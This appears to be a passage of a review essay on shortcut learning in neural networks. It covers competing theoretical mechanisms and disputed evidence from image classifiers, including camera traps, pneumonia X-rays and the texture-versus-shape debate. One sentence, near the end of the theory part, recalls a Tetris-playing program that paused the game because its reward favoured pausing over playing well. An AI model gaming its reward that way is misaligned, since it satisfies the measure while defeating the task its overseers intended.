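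Evidence could also count against the first hypothesis. An easy feature that led to no failure would lower its probability from 50% to 40%, and a hard feature that led to a failure would lower it to 33%. Calling all 40 failures "shortcuts" would not change these probabilities.

Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid, in *Unification and Surprise*, consider Myrvold's view of evidence too narrow, because observations outside a theory's intended domain can also bear on it. For shortcuts, a more serious limitation is that Myrvold's measure doesn't distinguish causes from signs. A storm is more probable when the barometer is falling, but as Friedman notes, predicting the storm from the barometer doesn't help anyone understand why it occurred.

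### The example of jade

Evidence about one case doesn't always carry over to others with the same name. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, uses the example of jade, which people once believed was a single mineral but which is in fact two, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose people examine millions of pieces of jade, find them all green, and later learn that every piece was jadeite. They have strong evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite, so they have tested only part of the claim that jade is green.

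Kim adds an argument against counting such evidence. Every black raven is also an example of "anything that is a raven or a swan is black". If black ravens confirmed that statement, they would also confirm what it implies, that all swans are black.

Some classes with subdivisions don't have this problem. What people learn from African emeralds holds for other emeralds because they are alike in the ways that matter, which Kim takes to depend mainly on microstructure in the case of minerals. The unifying hypothesis depends on whether shortcuts are more like emeralds or jade. If image classifiers and language models rely on easy features for different reasons, then studies of image classifiers, however many, don't support conclusions about language models, just as studies of jadeite don't support conclusions about nephrite, the other mineral called jade.

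Kim goes on to argue that if pain has different physical bases in humans and reptiles, there can't be a unified science of pain. McClamrock rejects this conclusion in *Emergence Unscathed*. One reason to doubt it is that physical details sometimes don't matter to an explanation. Kitcher describes a party trick in which someone winds a telephone cord around a pair of scissors so that it looks knotted. The cord comes off easily, but only if you start with a twist that isn't obvious. People who miss the twist can struggle for hours, each making different movements. The topology of the cord explains all their failures, despite their different causal histories, and would do so whatever the cord was made of. The failures of systems that differ internally could likewise follow one rule.

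### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that shortcut learning unifies these failures can mean three things, from weakest to strongest. The failures may share a description, meaning only that they all fit the definition of a shortcut. They may share a rule, meaning that one regularity predicts failures across domains, for example that networks prefer an easier feature unless another is more predictive by a certain margin. Or they may share a mechanism, meaning that they have one cause, as gravity causes both the moon's orbit and a stone's fall.

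| Strength | Evidence needed | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared description | The systems pass i.i.d. tests and fail OOD where the intended rule would succeed | Many of the failures don't fit, for instance because the system already went wrong in training |
| Shared rule | A rule fitted in one domain correctly predicts failures in another, from features measured in advance | Ease in one domain says nothing about failure in another, or each domain needs its own rule |
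| Shared mechanism | Changing the proposed cause changes the failures in every domain as predicted | Removing the cause cures the failures in one domain but not in another |

A shared description is the easiest to establish, and for the central cases it is nearly true by definition, which is the circularity objection. It can still help engineers choose what kind of test to run, just as the word "jade" is useful to jewelers.

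A shared rule would be much more informative but wouldn't establish a shared mechanism. Some researchers report that incomes in developed countries follow the same exponential distribution as the energies of atoms in a gas. Even if they are right, the match alone doesn't show that the same mechanism produces both distributions.

Testing for a shared mechanism is also harder than the table suggests. If a remedy works for images but not for language, the two failures may still have the same cause, which the remedy removed only for images. Tracing a single failure in detail is not enough either. Kitcher illustrates this with noble gases such as neon, which seldom react with other elements. Many things are true of a sample of neon that fails to react, and chemists can identify its full outer electron shell as the reason only because they have a general theory of how other elements combine. By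 the same reasoning, a mechanism for shortcut learning would also have to explain why some networks learn the intended rule.

Geirhos and colleagues don't specify how strong a claim they are making. "Symptoms of the same underlying problem" suggests a mechanism, a shared cause of the failures, while "can be seen as" suggests a description. They attribute shortcuts to an opportunity in the data combined with a network's inductive bias, which is the beginning of a mechanism. But without a way to measure that bias, their explanation can't predict which opportunities a network will take.

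## Why networks rely on some predictive features and neglect others

Geirhos and colleagues left open what inductive bias leads a network to rely on some predictive features and neglect others. Several groups of theorists have studied this question by building small datasets in which they know every feature, training a network, and proving or measuring which features it uses. They agree that a feature's predictivity alone doesn't determine whether a network will rely on it, but they disagree about what else matters.

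### Separating predictivity from availability

In the artificial data of Hermann and colleagues, each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut feature and z_c for the core feature. Each number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on μ when the label is +1 and on −μ when it is −1. The best guess from one number alone is its sign, so they define its predictivity ρ as the chance that the sign matches the label:

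ρ = Pr(sign(z) = y) = ½ [1 + erf(μ/√2)]

Here erf is the error function, which gives areas under a bell curve. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to μ ≈ 1.28, and 0.85 corresponds to μ ≈ 1.04.

The network never sees these two numbers directly. It sees an input x of 100 numbers, in which each feature lies along its own random direction w:

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

The factor α is the feature's amplification. Raising it is like repeating the feature many times in the input or giving it a wider range. The researchers also vary availability by nesting a feature, which means passing it through several layers of a random nonlinear network before adding it to x. A classifier then has to undo those layers to recover the feature. Neither amplification nor nesting affects how well the underlying number predicts the label.

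Suppose the core feature has a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut 0.85, the two have a correlation of 0.6 within each class, and the shortcut is 64 times as amplified as the core. Linear discriminant analysis then gives the optimal rule, which is the sign of

0.42 z_s + 1.03 z_c

The optimal rule, using both features, is right about 90.7% of the time, compared with 90% for the core feature alone and 85% for the shortcut alone. It therefore relies only slightly on the shortcut. Amplifying the shortcut doesn't change how much a classifier should rely on it, because the classifier can cancel the amplification by making its weight along the shortcut's direction 64 times smaller. Hermann and colleagues trained a network with eight layers of 128 units on 3,200 such examples, and it relied on the shortcut more than the optimal rule does.

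On the same data, deeper networks had a larger bias. Networks of ReLU units also had a larger bias than linear networks when both features had a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut was amplified 32 times. A linear unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, and a ReLU unit does the same but replaces negative sums with zero. A single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce a bias. When both features had the same amplification, networks preferred the less nested one.

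The researchers then turned the two numbers into the colors of a circle and a square in an image. As the circle grew relative to the square, ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, relied more on the circle. At four times the relative size, the network was biased toward the circle even when the square's color was the better predictor. This may partly explain why classifiers use backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does. In the Waterbirds images, enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's color each made networks rely more on the bird.

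### The kernel argument

Hermann and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation for very wide networks, to explain why nonlinear units matter. Training such a network is roughly equivalent to predicting each new answer from the training examples, weighted by a fixed measure of similarity called the kernel. The kernel breaks down into patterns over the inputs, called eigenfunctions, each with its own eigenvalue. The network learns the patterns with large eigenvalues fastest.

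For their data, they prove that a linear network with two layers has only one eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue. An approximation of the ReLU network has two, one linear and one curved. They then ask how the prediction would change if one feature became slightly more available. With a single eigenfunction, the change makes the whole prediction larger or smaller without altering its shape, and their comparison disregards size. With two, the change alters the mixture, and the prediction takes a new shape. Which feature the ReLU network is more sensitive to depends on the sign of

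(α_s μ_s)² − (α_c μ_c)²

If the result is positive, the network is more sensitive to the shortcut. In the example above, α_s μ_s is about 66 and α_c μ_c is 1.28. The two would be equal if the shortcut were amplified about 1.24 times as much as the core, so a modest advantage in availability can outweigh a small disadvantage in predictivity.

This formula gives the direction of the bias but not its size. The difference appears only in the ninth derivative, so it is tiny for small changes. The proof also assumes that examples of the same class hardly vary. Under that assumption, the linear network's single eigenfunction weights each number by α²μ, which already favors the amplified shortcut by a factor of more than 3,000. The theorem therefore shows only that a linear network passes a narrow test of sensitivity, not that it weights the features correctly. The experiments are better evidence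 that linear networks have little bias on these data.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) drops the assumption of small variation and finds that linear networks can favor shortcuts too. It treats the training data as clusters. In Waterbirds, for example, waterbirds on water form a large cluster and waterbirds on land a small one. Suppose the cluster centers lie at right angles to one another. For a cluster that has a share π of the data and a center at distance m from the origin,

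eigenvalue = V + πm²

final weight = πm / (V + πm²)

where V is the average variance within clusters. The table applies these formulas to a cluster with 45% of the data and one with 5%, both with m = 1. The middle column shows how much error remains along the small cluster's direction when the error along the large cluster's direction has fallen to 1%.

| Variance V | Eigenvalues (large, small) | Error left for small cluster | Final weights (large, small) |
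|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.46, 0.06 | 55% | 0.98, 0.83 |
| 1 | 1.45, 1.05 | 4% | 0.31, 0.05 |

The feature a network learns first is not always the one it relies on most after training, though researchers often treat the two as the same. When clusters are tight, the network learns the common pattern much sooner than the other but ends up relying on both about equally. When clusters are spread out, it learns both at similar speeds but ends up relying mostly on the common one.

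### Simplicity bias

In most of the experiments by Hermann and colleagues, a straight boundary can separate the classes about as well as either feature allows. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied features that need differently shaped boundaries. They define a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to reach the best accuracy the feature allows. The boundary needs one piece if low values always mean one class and high values the other, and four if the classes alternate in five bands.

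In one experiment, researchers trained several kinds of network on a dataset with one linear feature and 49 five-band features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. They then shuffled the values of some features among the examples, which broke the link between those features and the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 banded features did not change the networks' answers and left their confidence essentially the same. Yet the networks could learn the banded features, because they reached 100% accuracy when trained without the linear feature.

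In another test, the linear feature was only 95% predictive, while each of the other features, now with seven bands, was still fully predictive. Fully connected networks relied on the linear feature anyway and scored about 95% on new data from the same distribution, so the bias reduced accuracy even without a distribution shift.

In a version with images, Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a picture of a car or truck, so that the digit and the vehicle always indicated the same class. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone. The researchers also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. With d input features, training makes the weight on a linear feature roughly √d times as large as the weight on a three-band feature.

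Calling the digit simpler is a plausible judgment, but nobody checked it by counting the straight pieces needed to recognize a truck. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier work used such semi-artificial images because it had no general and rigorous definition of a feature. They provide one, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation of failures outside the laboratory depends on the further hypothesis that spurious features are simple.

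Separating the stars from the moons by position takes only one straight piece, yet only the fully connected network relied on position. The number of straight pieces depends only on the data, so it can't explain why the convolutional network differed. A useful measure of availability also has to take the network into account.

### Gradient starvation

Training adjusts a network's weights by following the gradient, which indicates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. Classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss. With two classes, the loss on one example is

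log(1 + e^(−m))

where m is the network's output in favor of the right answer. The strength of that example's pull on the weights is 1/(1 + e^m). It is 0.5 when the network is undecided (m = 0) and about 0.007 when m = 5. So if a shortcut is enough to bring m to 5, the example pulls on the weights about 75 times less than it did at first. The core feature may be present in the same example, but little training signal remains for learning it.

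*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a more general definition. They divide a wide network's output into its responses z to separate features, each with a strength s. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

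dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0

where the asterisk marks the response after training. In words, making feature 1 stronger leaves the network responding less to feature 2. They prove that this happens with cross-entropy loss, two classes, and two slightly coupled features of unequal strength.

One illustration of shortcut learning is a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow. A network trained on the book could learn to follow the arrows, and training would then do nothing to make it learn chess, although every page contains the information it needs. On this view, the problem is that the network fails to learn chess, since knowing about the arrows does no harm in itself.

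Their remedy, spectral decoupling, therefore penalizes large outputs so that no single feature can drive the loss close to zero. They tested it on colored digits, where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. Color matched the label in 80–90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. A standard network scored 23.7% on the test and the penalized one 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained without color. When the researchers removed the digits and showed only colors, the penalized network did just as badly as the standard one, which suggests that it had still learned color in addition to shape.

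This supports the proposed mechanism, with two reservations. First, the researchers used the test conditions to choose the penalty's strength. Second, a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them, which made color the better predictor in training. Even an optimal classifier would have relied heavily on color, so the experiment doesn't show that the standard network relied on it too much by Hermann and colleagues' definition.

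Gradient starvation also can't be the full explanation, because the bias Hermann and colleagues found appeared in networks trained with squared error. In very wide networks, each eigenfunction develops independently under that loss, so the coupling that Pezeshki and colleagues describe doesn't arise. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* reaches a similar conclusion by examining spectral decoupling. As the penalty in that method grows, a linear network trained with cross-entropy approaches the boundary it would have learned with squared error, which can still favor the larger clusters.

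### Rare exceptions

In the examples so far, the shortcut had some built-in advantage over the core feature, such as size or simplicity. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied tasks where a linear boundary on the core feature separates the classes perfectly and the shortcut is right only part of the time. Classifiers still relied on the shortcut, and the researchers identified two causes.

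One explanation, called geometric skew, concerns the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary leaves the widest gap to the nearest training examples. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on losses like cross-entropy approaches this classifier if it runs long enough.

Suppose a network classifies cows and camels using a core value and a background value. The core value is positive for cows and negative for camels, so it alone always gives the right answer. The background value is +2 for grass and −2 for sand. Most training cows stand on grass, with core values as low as 1. A few stand on sand, and the lowest core value among them is 4. For camels, the signs and backgrounds are reversed. The network could score each animal by the core value alone or by 0.4 × core + 0.3 × background, with a positive score meaning "cow" in both cases.

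| Cow | Core | Background | Core-only score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest training cow on grass | 1 | +2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hardest training cow on sand | 4 | −2 | 4 | 1 |
| New cow on sand | 1 | −2 | 1 | −0.2 |

Both rules classify every training example correctly. The gap is the lowest training score divided by the length of the rule's weights. For the core-only rule this is 1/1 = 1. For the combined rule it is 1/√(0.4² + 0.3²) = 2, the widest gap possible for these data. The combined rule is therefore the maximum-margin classifier, and it misclassifies the new cow as a camel. If the hardest training cow on sand had also had a core value of 1, the maximum-margin classifier would have given the background no weight.

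The example depends on the exceptions being easy to recognize, which can be expected because a small group is less likely to include very hard cases. Nagarajan and colleagues found that separating more images of digits required larger weights, so the few exceptions need much smaller weights than the whole dataset does. They prove that the classifier's reliance on the shortcut depends on the ratio of the weight size needed for the exceptions to that needed for the whole dataset. For a shortcut with values of +1 and −1, a ratio of 0.04 implies a shortcut weight of at least 0.6, and a ratio of 0.9 implies at most 0.11.

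The other cause, statistical skew, arises because training stops before it reaches the maximum-margin classifier. Suppose the shortcut agrees with the label in a share p of the examples. At the start of training, all examples contribute about equally to the gradient, so the first steps move the shortcut's weight in proportion to 2p − 1. The shortcut's relative influence then shrinks very slowly, like 1/ln t over training time t, so halving it requires squaring the training time, for instance from a thousand steps to a million.

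To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues duplicated the majority examples in a balanced dataset until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. Copies don't change the maximum-margin boundary, but networks trained on the enlarged dataset relied more on the shortcut. The researchers conclude that classifiers can learn to depend on a spurious correlation in more than one way, no matter how easy the task is.

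### Learning the shortcut first

Much of this theory covers linear classifiers or networks so wide that their internal features barely change during training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyze an ordinary two-layer ReLU network that learns new features. Each input has d entries of +1 or −1, and the label depends on whether the first two entries differ, a relation known as XOR. Neither entry alone predicts the label. The third entry is a shortcut that matches the label except in a small share λ of examples, and the remaining entries are noise.

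At the start, the shortcut feature and the XOR feature both grow at a rate proportional to their size, but the shortcut's growth rate also includes a constant term that is larger by a factor of roughly √d. The shortcut soon dominates the network's output. Most examples then have a large margin and contribute little to the gradient, which suppresses the XOR feature. With about as much data as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions.

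The second half of the proof requires λ to shrink toward zero as d grows. If exceptions stay common, the outcome may be different, because a shortcut that grows too strong makes large errors on them, and correcting those errors weakens it. In simulations with more exceptions, some units of the network eventually learned XOR while others kept the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyze an idealized network with one unit, in which the XOR feature grows at the rate

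R = 2λ(1 − λ) ln[(1 − λ)/λ]

This gives about 0.40 when 10% of the examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are. The unit eventually learns the core feature in both cases, but takes more than four times as long with 1% exceptions as with 10%.

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, report a case where a strong shortcut seems to help. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify the sum of five integers as odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest integer was odd or even. They ran each network from 30 random starting points and counted the runs that at some point reached 100% accuracy on examples where the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

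| Share of training examples that fit the shortcut | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 70% | 2 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| 90% | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

(Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that combine information from different positions in the input.)

Chou and Hoang's explanation is that the shortcut saturates. Once the network gets most examples right with high confidence, those examples contribute almost no gradient, and the exceptions to the shortcut dominate training. At 90%, the exceptions' gradient in the larger network ended up about 17 times as strong as that of the other examples. A network with enough capacity can use that signal to learn the real rule, while a smaller one keeps relying on the shortcut.

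The measurements fit this account but don't establish it, as Chou and Hoang acknowledge. In another of their four main tasks, a one-layer network did better than any two-layer one. Some runs found the rule and then lost it. In the 50% condition, the shortcut carried no information about the label, so the larger network's failure there was a failure to learn sums, not shortcut learning. The experiment doesn't show that adding a shortcut would improve the result on a task a network can already learn.

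Saturation and starvation are compatible. Both begin with a shortcut that makes gradients vanish on the examples it fits, but they differ in whether the shortcut has exceptions. If it fits every training example, as position does for the stars and moons, no gradient remains to teach the network the core feature. If there are exceptions, they continue to produce gradients, and the outcome depends on how many there are, how long training lasts and whether the network can learn the harder rule.

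### One mechanism or several?

The accounts broadly agree that a network improves fastest by using some features, and that this early success then reduces the pressure to learn others. They differ on why the network comes to favor a feature or keeps favoring it.

| Account | Why the network favors the shortcut | Loss in the main proof |
|---|---|---|
| Hermann and colleagues | It is larger in the input | Squared error |
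| *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* | It marks the largest clusters | Squared error |
| Shah and colleagues | It needs a simpler boundary | Hinge loss, which is zero beyond a set margin |
| Pezeshki and colleagues | It removes the gradient for other features | Cross-entropy |
| Nagarajan and colleagues | Exceptions are few and easy, or training is too short | Exponential loss, similar to cross-entropy |
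| LaBonte and Muthukumar | It is linear and gets a head start | Cross-entropy |

These causes are distinct. Multiplying a feature by 64 doesn't change how many straight pieces its decision boundary needs. Duplicating examples increases reliance on a feature without changing its size or simplicity. The causes also call for different remedies. Longer training should slowly reduce a statistical skew but would leave a geometric one in place, since the maximum-margin classifier itself uses the shortcut.

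So the theory doesn't yet support a shared mechanism in the strict sense, even for classifiers. It could still support a shared rule if one measure of availability accounted for all these effects and predicted which feature a network would use. The quantity αμ does this for one kind of artificial data. For real images, nobody can write down α, and the existing substitutes miss some shortcuts. Researchers working on language models and agents test a related quantity called extractability.

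Extending these proofs beyond supervised classification is a larger step, because they assume labeled answers, a fixed set of training data and a few features that the researcher has named in advance. Language models meet some of these conditions, since they train with cross-entropy on a known next word, but nobody has a list of the features in ordinary text. In reinforcement learning, the agent's behavior determines what data it sees. An agent that follows a shortcut may seldom reach the situations where the shortcut fails, and so may never collect the data that could correct it. Even if the theories were extended to reinforcement learning, they wouldn't account for the Tetris program that paused the game. They explain why a network prefers one predictor of the right answer to another, but the program's reward favored pausing over playing well.

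## Image classifiers: backgrounds, textures and adversarial examples

Image classifiers come closer than agents to meeting the assumptions of these theories, and they provide the best-known examples of shortcut learning. The evidence that shortcut learning explains their failures is strong for hospital scans, fairly strong for backgrounds and disputed for textures. Adversarial examples have a rival explanation that doesn't involve a shortcut feature.

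### Cows and camera traps

The cow on the beach comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). The researchers gave three photographs of cows to Clarifai, a commercial service that labels images. It labelled the cow on an alpine pasture "Cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels included "Water" and "Beach" but not "Cow", and for a third picture the closest label was "Mammal". The three photographs illustrate the error well, but they can't show how often it happens. They also can't show that the missing grass caused it, because the pictures differed in other ways.

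The measurements in the same paper come from camera traps, which biologists leave in one place to photograph passing animals, so the background in each camera's pictures hardly changes. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. They trained a convolutional network on pictures from even-numbered days at ten locations, then tested it on pictures from odd-numbered days at the same ten locations and at nine new ones. With empty pictures removed, it misidentified 19% of the animals at familiar locations and 41% at new ones.

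Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the errors to 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones, so the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations. Cropped pictures still contain a little background, but some of the gap probably comes from other differences between locations, such as lighting, camera type and the angle at which animals appear. Adding more pictures of the same places helped only a little. Using all the training images instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy on cropped pictures at new locations from 80.6% to 83.4%.

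Beery and colleagues also trained detectors, which had to draw a box around the animal, and the comparison with the classifier fits the shortcut account rather well. On a standard score for this task, one detector fell only from 77% at familiar locations to 70% at new ones, and the gap almost disappeared when it could use several frames of the same animal. Each location had its own mix of species, so a familiar background helps to name the animal but is much less useful for finding where it is in the picture. The classifier may therefore have had a shortcut that the detector lacked, although the researchers didn't test this explanation.

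### The hospital in the X-ray

The pneumonia study is better evidence because the researchers changed the suspected cause. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The records indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

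The score is the chance that a random X-ray with pneumonia ranks above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images scored 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. A rule that ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the two-source test. When tested on each source separately, so that knowing the hospital was no help, the network scored much lower, 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

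A separate network correctly identified the source of 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai X-rays. The metal token from the first section was a strong clue, but painting over it would not have removed the shortcut. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them, on average, were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence.

These results don't prove that the pneumonia network relied on which hospital a patient came from. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built five training sets with 10,000 patients from each source and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two sources.

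| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | Score on new images from both | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on the i.i.d. test and the worse it tended to do in Indiana. When the hospital did not predict pneumonia, the gap vanished. The researchers set the hospital's predictivity themselves and the failure followed, which is evidence that claims about a network relying on a particular feature usually lack.

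The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. Despite the shortcut, the original two-source network scored higher in Indiana (0.815) than networks trained on the NIH data alone (0.725) or the Mount Sinai data alone (0.756). The shortcut was harmful because a hospital relying on the internal test would have expected a score of 0.931.

### Traces that people can't see

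*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied cues that, unlike grass and metal tokens, people mostly can't see. These include traces left by a camera's settings or by JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding fine detail. Such traces can predict what is in a picture. For instance, photographs with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

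To test whether networks exploit such patterns, they assigned each ImageNet category one of 22 compression settings and recompressed every picture, using its category's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. As p rose, networks trained on these pictures did worse on the original test images and better on test images with the same planted pattern. The networks' internal features also became better predictors of how a picture had been resized and which company had made the camera, although the researchers had not planted any association between these properties and the categories.

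The natural association between compression and category in ImageNet is weak, about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly what planting with p = 5% would produce. Weak planted associations caused no noticeable loss of accuracy on the original test images. The experiment therefore shows that networks will use invisible traces if they are informative enough, but not that these traces make an ordinary ImageNet classifier much less accurate. For camera settings, Stojnić and colleagues compared three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs. Networks trained on the set with the strongest association were the most easily distracted when matching pictures of the same thing taken with different kinds of camera.

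The researchers suggest that networks favor these traces because they are simpler than concepts such as "football", but they didn't measure this. It is unclear how available a compression trace should be. It covers the whole picture, which should make it more available according to Hermann and colleagues' results on size, but it is extremely faint.

### The cat with elephant skin

The cat with elephant skin, mentioned in the first section, is probably the most famous example of a shortcut. It comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018; CNNs are convolutional neural networks). They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images. In most of them, shape and texture indicated different categories. They used only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly.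 People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories.

When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. For ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, the figure was 22.1%. Three other networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, where each picture has the texture of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer predicts the category. This network chose the shape 81% of the time. The architecture was the same, so the original preference for texture can't have been a fixed property of convolutional networks.

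They also tested a network that could only look at patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to contain the outline of a cat. The right answer was among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time on ImageNet, but only 10.0% of the time on Stylized-ImageNet. A network can therefore classify many ordinary photographs without using overall shape. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs relied on other cues enough that it scored just 16.4% on the stylized pictures, while one trained on stylized pictures scored 82.6% on ordinary ones.

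### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion. They have three objections to the images and the procedure:

- **The cues are mixed.** The "texture" of a chair, when transferred to a boat, also carries color and recognizable bits of chair.
- **Texture gets more space.** Style transfer paints the texture over the background as well as the object. A network that adds up evidence from all over the picture will receive more evidence for the texture.
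- **The answer buttons favored shape.** People chose by clicking on icons that were silhouettes of the categories, which may have encouraged them to go by outline when in doubt.

Burgert and colleagues also distinguish preferring a cue from relying on it. When texture and shape conflict in a picture, a network may follow texture because it is more prominent there, yet still manage without texture in an ordinary photograph. To measure reliance, they removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs and recorded how much accuracy remained. They smoothed surfaces with a filter that preserves edges, converted pictures to gray, or cut them into square tiles and shuffled the tiles. Shuffling nine large tiles destroys an object's overall shape but leaves its parts intact. Shuffling thirty-six small tiles also breaks up the parts, which they call suppressing local shape. Twenty people did the same task,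 this time choosing from written category names.

| Share of original accuracy kept | 9 tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

(A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and combines information across all of them. CLIP trains one to match pictures with their captions.)

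Smoothing the texture left the standard ResNet-50 with 80% of its accuracy, while shuffling small tiles did far more damage. If the network depended mainly on texture, smoothing should have hurt it most. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance.

The filter and the shuffling may not have been equally severe, which weakens the comparison. By the researchers' measures, the filter left about 52% of the texture signal, while shuffling 36 tiles left about 18% of the shape signal. These tiles were only about 37 pixels wide, so shuffling them would also have broken up any larger surface pattern. The two texture measures stayed at 100% after shuffling, but they capture fine variation and would probably miss such damage. A ResNet-50 had also classified most of the 800 photographs with unusual confidence, and such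 photographs may contain more redundant clues than typical pictures.

### Two replies

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to make the comparison fair. They measured how much each alteration blurred the distinction between categories, using a fixed set of simple image statistics instead of a neural network. If J is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, the damage is

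1 − J(altered) / J(original)

They then compared suppressing texture with suppressing shape at equal levels of damage. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy when texture was suppressed, which reverses the 2025 conclusion.

Matching is a good idea, but it may not explain the reversed result, because Jiang and colleagues also used different alterations. They used ordinary blurring to disrupt texture and a smooth warping of the picture to disrupt shape. At one representative setting, before any matching, four of the five networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy when images were blurred and 72% when they were warped. Blurring also softens edges. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, it preserves 66% of the shape signal, compared with 80% for the edge-preserving filter. Some of the loss attributed to texture could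 therefore be a loss of shape. Jiang and colleagues restrict their conclusion to the alterations, networks, images and statistics they used.

A different reply concerns the original images. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, had 88 people identify the shape or the texture in images from the 2018 set. Agreement about the textures was low, at 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers also object to counting only answers that match one of the two cues. When convolutional networks could choose from all their usual labels, they named the shape in 4% of cases, the texture in 21% and neither in about three quarters. With so few answers matching either cue, the ratio of shape to texture answers is a poor measure of how well a network uses either one.

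Kim and colleagues built a test with 6,000 images from 20 categories, half of them easiest to recognize by shape (such as hourglasses) and half by texture (such as brain coral). It scores a network by how high it ranks the right label. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the old test. But the new images come from hand-picked categories and present clean shape and texture cues separately, so a network could recognize both kinds equally well and still follow texture whenever the two disagree.

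These results are compatible if the experiments measured different things. When shape and texture conflict, standard networks tend to follow texture, perhaps partly because it covers more of the image. They can use either cue when it is clean. How much they depend on each cue in ordinary photographs is still unsettled, because estimates vary with the method used to remove it.

### What remains of the texture example

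The claim that classifiers rely on texture and ignore shape now looks too strong. A network that ignored shape should not lose most of its accuracy when someone shuffles an object's parts, unless the shuffling also ruined the texture. An ordinary ResNet-50 seems to combine several cues that partly substitute for one another, unlike the networks trained on Shah and colleagues' artificial data, which used one simple feature and ignored 49 others.

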